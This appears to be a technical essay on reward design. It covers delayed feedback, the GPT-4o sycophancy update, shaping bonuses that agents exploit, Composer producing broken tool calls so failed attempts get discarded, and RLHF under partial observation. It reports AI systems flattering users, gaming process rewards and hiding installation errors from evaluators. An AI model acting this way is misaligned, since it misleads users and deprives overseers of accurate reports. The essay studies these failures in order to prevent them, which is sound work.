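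A short follow-up can miss most of what matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if feedback covers N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible reward per step. Without the factor γᴺ⁺¹, this would be the largest difference that two policies could ever have, so γᴺ⁺¹ is the share that may remain hidden. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a follow-up of 10 days can leave 90% hidden, one of 100 days 36%, and one of 300 days 5%. The bound describes the worst case, but a bug that surfaces on day 40 really does contribute nothing to a ten-day follow-up.

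The chatbots were also small models from 2023 and 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on a narrow task. The best documented case involving a large model in general use is an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

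OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases. The accounts therefore do not show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

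Offline evaluations generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with the rest, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user data and later called this the wrong decision.

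The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the error. It measured thumbs ratings, usage and preferences between responses, and the new training signal also consisted of thumbs ratings. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then appears as an improvement in the test. A larger test would have shown the same apparent improvement with greater statistical certainty.

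Afterwards, OpenAI decided to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training, but it did not explain in either account how it would measure this.

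### What longer studies found

Several studies have since followed users for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic AI found the conversation more helpful and felt better understood than users of the neutral one. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

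The effect is small, and the time people spent with others did not change. Still, the sycophantic AI got better session ratings than the neutral one but did worse on the later measure. Letting users choose doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of AI that seeks a relationship with the user. People felt better at first, but the benefit faded, and the trial found no effect on their emotional or social health. The early signal was too optimistic, though it did not point to a measurable harm.

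Ratings from ordinary use differ when people learn the outcome before they rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. An AI classifier flagged those in which the user might form false beliefs or hand over personal judgements and decisions to the assistant. Users gave these interactions a thumbs-up more often than average. But when users had already acted on the assistant's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, they often expressed regret and gave a thumbs-up far less often than average.

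However, when users had come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average even if they had acted on it. A later rating corrects an early one only if the user has since learned what happened. The comparison is observational, so Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### Late outcomes as training signals

Proposals to train on late outcomes have become more specific. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should take account of long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and identity. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking volunteers about outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers only to evaluate models, and would start training on the answers after validating them.

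Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Features of single responses** that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user consider another person's perspective. Researchers would have to check that these features actually predict good outcomes.
2. **A model that predicts the eventual outcome** from the first part of a conversation. Developers can use its predictions as rewards for intermediate steps, though such rewards can bring errors of their own.
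3. **Comparisons of whole conversations** by how they turned out, which require outcome data for each one.

The first two are still forecasts. If the predictor learns that cheerful users rarely report regret, for instance, a policy can raise its score by cheering users up. Outcomes that developers collect later are harder to influence this way, but they take more work to gather and arrive too late for a quick update.

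Follow-up answers can also be sparse and biased, and collecting them may invade privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept these objections but respond that using engagement data, the usual alternative, also affects people's long-term outcomes, without anyone checking how. They want participation to be voluntary and data collection kept to a minimum. Another objection is that the approach is paternalistic, because someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. To address this, they would let users choose such a mode and overrule its advice. They consider immediate preferences good enough for coding, which is true when users can test the code on the spot, but these preferences can't account for bugs that surface weeks later.

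Developers of deployed systems have so far made more cautious use of user reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains chatbots for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up and found two errors of timing:

- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and rate the final answer instead, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many.
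- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so the predictor also rewards flattery.

Nie and colleagues therefore used these predictions to help select training examples rather than to reward the policy directly. They judged each new version by a seven-day A/B test of how many people used it and how much. In one case, the reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but usage per active user was 2.9% lower in the A/B test. A week of usage is a later signal than a thumbs-up, but it measures engagement, which doesn't show whether the conversations did people any good.

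### Comparing early and late rankings

Developers can test an early reward without rebuilding their training process. The test needs at least two models, such as the current version and a candidate trained on the early reward.

**List what becomes known after the reward.** For each item, note when it becomes known and whether the system could improve it merely by sounding convincing. For a coding assistant, the list might look like this:

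| Time after the edit | What becomes known | Can persuasive wording alone improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Whether the user accepts the edit | Yes |
| Minutes | Whether independent tests pass | No |
| Days | Whether a colleague approves the change | Partly |
| Weeks | Whether someone has to undo the edit or fix a bug in it | Mostly not |

If the list is empty, delay is not the problem. Otherwise, the best choice is the earliest item that would reveal the errors that matter and whose result cannot be improved by wording. Passing tests may be enough for a small function, while a change to a payment system may need weeks of use.

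**Evaluators can check an early reward by following a random sample of users until the outcome is known.** They assign users to the models at random, record the early reward for everyone, and later collect the outcome. The outcome should come from records where possible, because users who still believe a false answer will report a good outcome. The sample can be small if the difference between models is large. About 25 users per model would have been enough in the shopping study, while detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction takes about 390.

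Missing replies can hide the problem. Suppose 30% of users regret following the advice, but only 20% of those users answer the follow-up, compared with 60% of the others. The measured regret rate is then 12.5%. Different reply rates between the models suggest this error, but equal rates don't rule it out, so it is worth trying again to reach some of the people who did not reply.

To check an early reward, evaluators can rank the models twice, once by that reward and once by the later outcome. If the rankings agree by more than chance would explain, the early reward is good enough for choosing between these models. The comparison needs repeating after each substantial round of training on the early reward, since training can break the link between the reward and the outcome. If a model leads on the early reward and trails on the outcome, that reward is unsuitable for training or selecting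 models until the cause is clear. If the early reward shows no difference between models and the outcome shows a large one, as in the shopping study, more early ratings will not help, and the money is better spent on following more users.

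## Checking shaped rewards and discarded records

Developers can reward progress towards an outcome instead of forecasting it. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that the true measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that such sparse rewards are hard to learn from. Developers therefore often replace them with denser ones, which experts usually find by trial and error. If a coding assistant solves a hard task once in 1,000 attempts, a bonus for each newly passing test lets it learn from the other 999 too.

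A shaped reward can mislead even when every bonus is correct for its step. A training set from which developers have removed records can also mislead, even if every remaining record is correct. These errors show up only in totals, such as the sum of the bonuses over a stretch of behaviour or the number of missing records.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Suppose developers give an agent a bonus of +1 for each step towards a goal, but no penalty for steps away from it. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back earns +1 every second step, although it ends up back where it started. Each bonus is correct, because the agent did get closer. The error is the missing −1 for stepping back, which nobody can find by checking only the bonuses the agent received.

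With a discount factor γ of 0.99, walking to the goal has a return of 12.77, while pacing back and forth forever has a return of 50.25. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10.81 and 5.26, so the same bonus does no harm. Pacing has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.96, so a reward can work well in one training run and fail in another with a longer horizon.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

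A similar case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the company had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never completed the course, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Every hit earned the correct number of points under the game's rules. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

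### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

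(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). For an agent that never stops, the total converges to the same value as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent cannot change this total because it does not choose its starting state.

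In the example, Φ is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward pays 0.99 · (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and stepping back again pays 0.99 · (−3) + 2 = −0.97. The returns are:

| Behaviour | No bonus | +1 for each step closer | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 9.80 | 12.77 | 12.80 |
| Paces back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 3.00 |

The potential-based bonus adds 3.00 to both behaviours, so walking to the goal keeps its lead of 9.80.

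By the theorem, a policy is optimal under the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal under the original reward. The bonuses change the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that the values of all other policies also shift by this amount, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

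The guarantee has several conditions:

- **The bonus must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must stay fixed during training.** *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from a prediction of how much text a model has left to write, notes that the guarantee no longer applies directly if developers update the potential along with the policy.
- **The potential must be 0 where the episode ends.** *HarnessMDP* (2026) states this condition for episodes of fixed length. Otherwise the agent keeps the potential of its last state, and the total depends on where it stops.
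- **Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach the end state**, as Klassen explains. An agent that could pace forever would otherwise have no well-defined return.

Some developers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, rewards each increase in a measure of progress that reaches 1 exactly when the final check passes. A successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one, and failed attempts score higher the further they get. The agent can therefore learn from tasks it cannot yet solve, but the average reward can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose a cautious edit always stops at 0.9 without passing, while a thorough repair passes half the time and otherwise reaches 0.2. The cautious edit averages 0.9 and the repair averages 0.6.

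The theorem also does not cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as starting the agent with the potential as its first estimate of each state's value. A good potential can therefore speed up learning, and a poor one can slow it down. Shaping does not correct errors in the original reward either. If deleting a failing test earns the full reward for success, it still earns that reward after shaping.

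Language models now also write shaped rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, because nothing forces them into the potential-based form. Bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory scores best. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by having the language model write a measure of progress, which serves as the potential. A mistake in that measure may slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

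### Gaming rewards for reasoning steps

When a language model solves a mathematical problem, developers can reward each step of its reasoning with a score from a process reward model, which is trained to judge single steps. Adding up these scores creates the same incentive as the bonus for stepping forward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on a reward for correct answers plus a process reward model's score for each step. It became less accurate than a model trained on the reward for correct answers alone. In one example, the first five steps of a solution scored between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78. The model then kept adding steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. The added steps shown in the example scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the return reached 146.42. The process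 reward model correctly gave the empty steps low scores, but the return kept growing because those scores were positive and the number of steps was almost unlimited.

Gao and colleagues tried two corrections, and both made training more stable. One subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to 0, so an extra step cannot add to the return. The other rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed over the solution, much as potentials do.

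*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of the step rewards with their minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Models trained with the sum learned to write only preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and never solved the problem. Switching to the minimum brought them about level with models trained on checked answers, with 30% as many training steps. Some gaming remained, including answers with one step or none. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems reduced this gaming further.

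Averaging the scores can let a model raise its reward by changing how it divides a solution into steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. Under this reward, a wrong solution with four correct steps and one mistake earns 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the same solution earns 0.4 · 0.95 = 0.38. The models learned to split simple operations this way, and this reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four compared. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and models responded by putting the entire solution into one step.

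Process reward models can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues trained models using only the final verdict of a process reward model that explained its judgement of each step, and they enforced a strict answer format. Accuracy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. Without the format rules, the trained models appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the process reward model graded that problem and gave it the maximum score.

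A better formula for combining scores cannot make up for errors in the scores themselves. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, using the last or the lowest score as the reward instead of the sum. Policies trained only on these rewards earned rewards above 0.9 on competition problems, while their accuracy stayed below 4%. About 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. The low accuracy alone proves little, because the policies started from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, for which such problems are very hard. The stronger evidence is that the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy stagnated. With the lowest score as the reward, the policy learned to write minimal answers with too little content to contain errors.

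### Discarded records

Cursor's coding model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues report that the company at first discarded training examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Discarding these examples looks like ordinary data cleaning, since a malformed command is weak evidence about the quality of the code.

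Consider 100 tasks with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The model solves 90% of the 70 easy tasks and 20% of the 30 hard ones:

| | Attempts every task | Breaks a tool call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 100 | 70 |
| Tasks solved | 69 | 63 |
| Success rate in the kept records | 69% | 90% |
| Average reward in the kept records | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The model solves six fewer tasks, but its recorded success rate rises from 69% to 90%. A reviewer who rechecked all 70 remaining records would find no mistake, because the error is in which records were kept. This is a selection error, as when users who regret following advice do not answer a follow-up survey. Here training makes the error worse, because the policy influences which records are kept.

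Training can produce this behaviour without ever rewarding a broken call. On hard tasks, an honest attempt has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely. Examples with broken calls are discarded, so they have no effect on the model. As honest attempts on hard tasks become rarer, broken calls make up a growing share of the model's outputs on those tasks. On easy tasks, honest attempts average +0.8 and become more likely, so the behaviour develops only where the model tends to fail.

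Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. The reward for a broken call has to be lower than the average reward for an honest attempt at a hard task. In the example above, keeping the records with a reward of 0 would not have been enough, because 0 is still higher than −0.6.

Discarding records creates this incentive only if the policy can influence which ones are discarded. A server failure that deletes 5% of episodes at random only makes the data set smaller. Discarding episodes that exceed a time limit can create it, because the policy affects how long an episode lasts. Some developers exclude from training any answer that exceeds the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which this made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from the practice in small trials and kept the long episodes in its training data.

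### Edits that the model did not make

Composer's shift from risky edits to clarifying questions had a similar cause, although Cursor had discarded nothing. If an edit has a 40% chance of a +1 reward and otherwise gets −1, its average reward is −0.2, so asking a question for a reward of 0 is the better choice however clear the request was. Jackson and colleagues attribute the problem to a quirk of the reward function that kept the incentive to ask questions from ever reversing.

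An aggregate measure, Composer's edit percentage plotted over time, exposed the problem. A measure of quality per edit could have hidden it or even made it look like progress. Suppose users keep 95% of 80 safe edits and 40% of 20 risky ones, which is 84% of all edits. If the model stops making the risky edits, the figure rises to 95%, but users have eight fewer useful edits, a loss that shows up only in the number of edits per request.

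Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in production than in a simulation, because real users want the work done and react when it is not. Those reactions help only if training uses them. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their reactions did not affect the training.

For Composer 2, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. The team kept watching for new behaviour during training. At one point the model began to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, and at another it used only the terminal. Cursor occasionally adds another reward in response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every new component gives the policy something else to exploit, so each addition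 needs checking too.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons of trajectories

Developers who find a faulty reward usually edit it by hand and train again. They can instead learn the correction from people's judgements of whole trajectories, where the effect of many small bonuses is easier to see.

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, let users mark stretches of a trajectory that show unwanted behaviour and explain what is wrong with them. A model learns to recognize similar stretches, and the next round of training penalizes the agent for them. One test used a small grid in which the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. The agent turned on the spot, because this gave it a higher total reward than walking four steps to the goal. A single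 turn is often necessary, so the simulated user marked four turns in a row, which leave the agent facing the same way as before.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and add a learned correction g for each transition:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_original(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Their method repeats four steps:

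1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far and return to step 1.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method keeps the correction g close to zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. On the other pairs, it favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because faulty rewards are usually too generous. In the boat race, a comparison between circling in the lagoon and finishing slowly would mainly reduce the reward for hitting the same targets again. The method relaxes both tendencies over time, in case the original reward has other kinds of errors.

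Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and on a small grid world. In the traffic simulation, the original reward was the vehicles' average speed, and the trained policy made autonomous cars block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles could not merge and slow the traffic. After the first round of comparisons, reward repair matched or beat every competing method in all four environments. It also matched or beat them when the reference policy was random.

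The preferences in these tests were also simulated, using the true reward with some random noise. Real raters make systematic errors too, and the method would carry those errors into the correction. In the insulin simulation, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

### Checking loops, discards and behaviour rates

The first check needs no trained model. Developers list every short sequence of actions that brings the system back to where it was, or to a state that is no better, and add up the bonuses along the way. For a coding assistant, the list might begin like this:

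| Loop | Bonus | Sum | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a passing test, then repair it | +1 for each newly passing test | +1 | −1 for each newly failing test |
| Run the same tests again | +0.1 for each test run | +0.1 | Pay only for the first run after a change |
| Add an unused function, then delete it | +0.2 for removing unused code | +0.2 | −0.2 for adding unused code |

The bonuses around a loop should sum to 0 when γ = 1. If the system can get from any state to any other, bonuses that sum to 0 around every loop are differences of some potential, so developers don't need to find the potential. They still have to check separately that the agent cannot keep a bonus by stopping early. If a loop has a positive sum, developers can judge how serious the problem is by adding up the bonuses over a whole episode. A two-step loop worth +1 gives the agent 50 in an episode of 100 steps.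 That is harmless if the reward for success is 1,000, but if the reward is only 10, the agent gets more from looping than from succeeding. Loops that sum to 0 also matter when the penalties for finishing the task exceed the reward, as in the grid where the agent only turned.

The next step is to count the episodes that started but did not end up in the training data, broken down by reason. If a share d of the episodes is missing and the success rate among the rest is p, the true success rate lies between (1 − d)p and (1 − d)p + d. In the example with broken tool calls, d is 30% and p is 90%, so the true rate is between 63% and 93%. With 1% missing, the range is only one percentage point wide. Even a small missing share deserves attention if it grows from one version to the next or is higher on difficult tasks. About 1,140 requests per version are enough to detect a rise in the missing share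 from 2% to 4% with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Finally, developers can track how often the system takes actions such as editing, asking questions, making tool calls that fail or deleting tests. These rates should be per request, not per edit, and using a fixed set of prompts helps to separate changes in the model from changes in what users ask for. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow drift. If a new version comes out every five hours and each release lowers the edit rate by 0.5%, no single release looks unusual, but after a week the rate is about 15% lower. Comparing with a version from several weeks ago makes the decline obvious. The earlier version may have edited too often, however, so someone still has to read a sample of the requests on which the two versions differ to judge whether the decline is bad.

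## Checking what the evaluators could see

Evaluators usually see an assistant's final answer and perhaps a log, but not every file it opened or every command it ran, so they guess at the rest. If their guesses are systematically wrong, their feedback will be too, and the assistant can earn better ratings by changing what they see instead of doing better work.

### What ordinary RLHF learns from a partial view

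Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such evaluators. Let τ be a trajectory, G(τ) its true return and O(τ) the part of it that the evaluator sees, such as a log. An evaluator who sees o forms a belief B(τ′ | o), which is the probability they give to each trajectory τ′ that might have happened. They value what they see at the average return under this belief:

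(B·G)(o) = Σ B(τ′ | o) · G(τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′

Ordinary RLHF fits a return function G̃ to the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. What it learns follows in three steps:

1. The probability that the evaluator prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is the logistic function of (B·G)(O(τ₁)) − (B·G)(O(τ₂)), up to a scale factor.
2. The fitted model predicts the logistic function of G̃(τ₁) − G̃(τ₂), with the same scale factor.
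3. The logistic function never takes the same value twice. With unlimited data, the predictions therefore match the choices only if the two differences are equal for every pair, so G̃(τ) = (B·G)(O(τ)) + constant.

Lang and colleagues call (B·G)(O(τ)) the observation return, G_obs(τ), which measures how good a trajectory looks. The developers want a policy π with a high average true return, J(π), but training maximizes the average observation return, J_obs(π). More comparisons only bring the fitted model closer to G_obs. Training directly on comparisons with DPO has the same problem.

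The derivation assumes that a trajectory always produces the same observation and that evaluators weigh the possibilities correctly given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues think the second assumption is optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a trajectory. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

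E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

For a policy, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages over its trajectories. Two kinds of failure follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error E⁺ than the reference policy, and it looks better (higher J_obs).
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error E⁻ than the reference policy, but it is actually worse (lower J).

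Neither definition involves intent. Overjustification is a problem even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem states that if RLHF produces a policy π that is not truly optimal, π must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy π\*. The proof needs only the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging this over each policy's trajectories and subtracting gives

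[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π\*)] + [E⁻(π\*) − E⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π looks better than π\* but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. π shows deceptive inflation if the first is positive and overjustification if the second is. The theorem does not cover ties, in which π\* looks exactly as good as π.

Finding an overestimate doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues give an example in which evaluators overestimate the chosen action, but it is still the best one available.

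### Hiding an installation error

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. It can keep the normal log, which reports success or failure, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation another 10, and a failed one −5. A hidden failure carries an extra penalty r, here 1, so it is worth −6.

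If the log reports the drivers and says nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers or it hid a failure. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The table shows the average returns for two chances of success and two levels of suspicion:

| Chance of success | Policy | True return | Apparent return, p_H = 50% | Apparent return, p_H = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
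| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install with the normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install with the normal log | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to install it with the normal log. An evaluator with 50% suspicion still rewards hiding errors, because doing so looks 1 point better than the best policy even though it is actually half a point worse. These two gaps add up to the overestimation error of 1.5, as the theorem requires.

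The tipping point depends on what happens after a failure. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. The evaluator values a silent log at 1 − 6p_H, so hiding the failure looks better as long as 1 − 6p_H > −4, or p_H < 5/6. For any penalty r, the threshold is

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent explanation (p_H = 80%) will therefore still reward hiding failures. The threshold falls to 50% if the extra penalty is 5, because a smaller suspicion then reduces the agent's reward by the same amount.

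Making evaluators more suspicious does not always fix the problem. When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With 50% suspicion, RLHF instead selects attempting the installation and hiding errors, and with 90% it selects attempting it with the normal log. The second choice is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding an error. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because stopping always produces the silent log, whereas hiding errors produces the same log at worst and a success message at best.

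In a second example, an agent can stop or install NumPy, a programming library. It can install with the normal log, which is silent on success, or with a long log that proves success but annoys the user. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1, and the long log subtracts 1 point when the installation succeeds. At a 50% chance of success, installing with the normal log gains 2 points over stopping, and installing with the long log gains 1.5. Stopping looks best to the evaluator if they think silence is more than 30% likely to mean success, and the long log looks best below that, so the normal log never looks best even though it is the best policy.

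### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If developers knew what evaluators believed when they saw each log, they could fit the choices to B·G instead of G. Lang and colleagues tried this on the two examples with a simulated evaluator whose exact choice probabilities were available for training:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the correct belief model |
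|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs with the normal log | Stops (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stops | Installs with the normal log (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Installs with the long log | Installs with the normal log (optimal) |

The belief model led to the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF did not in any of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes, the second CUDA case, to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the returns.

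The remaining uncertainty has an exact description. Let Γ be the map that turns a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some set of rewards can produce. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every function that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator sees. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect belief model, the true return function G is indistinguishable from

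G + G′ + constant, for any G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Adding G′ doesn't change any average the evaluator computes, so it doesn't change the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues call ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. The feedback determines the return function up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Suppose the evaluator considers these two possibilities equally likely. The true reward for success is 10 in both cases. A reward of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off would have the same average, and so lead to the same feedback. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the average return under these alternative rewards is 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for keeping the normal log. A learner that adopts these rewards will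 hide errors, even though it knows exactly what the evaluator believes.

The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, even though two trajectories share a log there too. Its other trajectories all have distinct logs, and they supply the missing value:

G(install Python, stop) = G(install Python, fail at NumPy) − G(fail at NumPy at once) + G(do nothing)

This works because returns are sums of state rewards and the trajectories share states. Once the return of stopping is known, the return of a silent success can be calculated from the evaluator's average for the silent log and their belief about which trajectory produced it. Feedback on some trajectories therefore determines the value of others that evaluators could not tell apart, which would not be possible with ratings of unrelated outputs.

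Choosing arbitrarily among the return functions that fit the feedback can do more harm than ignoring the problem. Lang and colleagues construct a case where ordinary RLHF finds the best action, but a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a bad one. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Nobody can in practice write down the probability a person assigns to every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these probabilities with a short list of features. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the feature "ball grasped" was present, they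 can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

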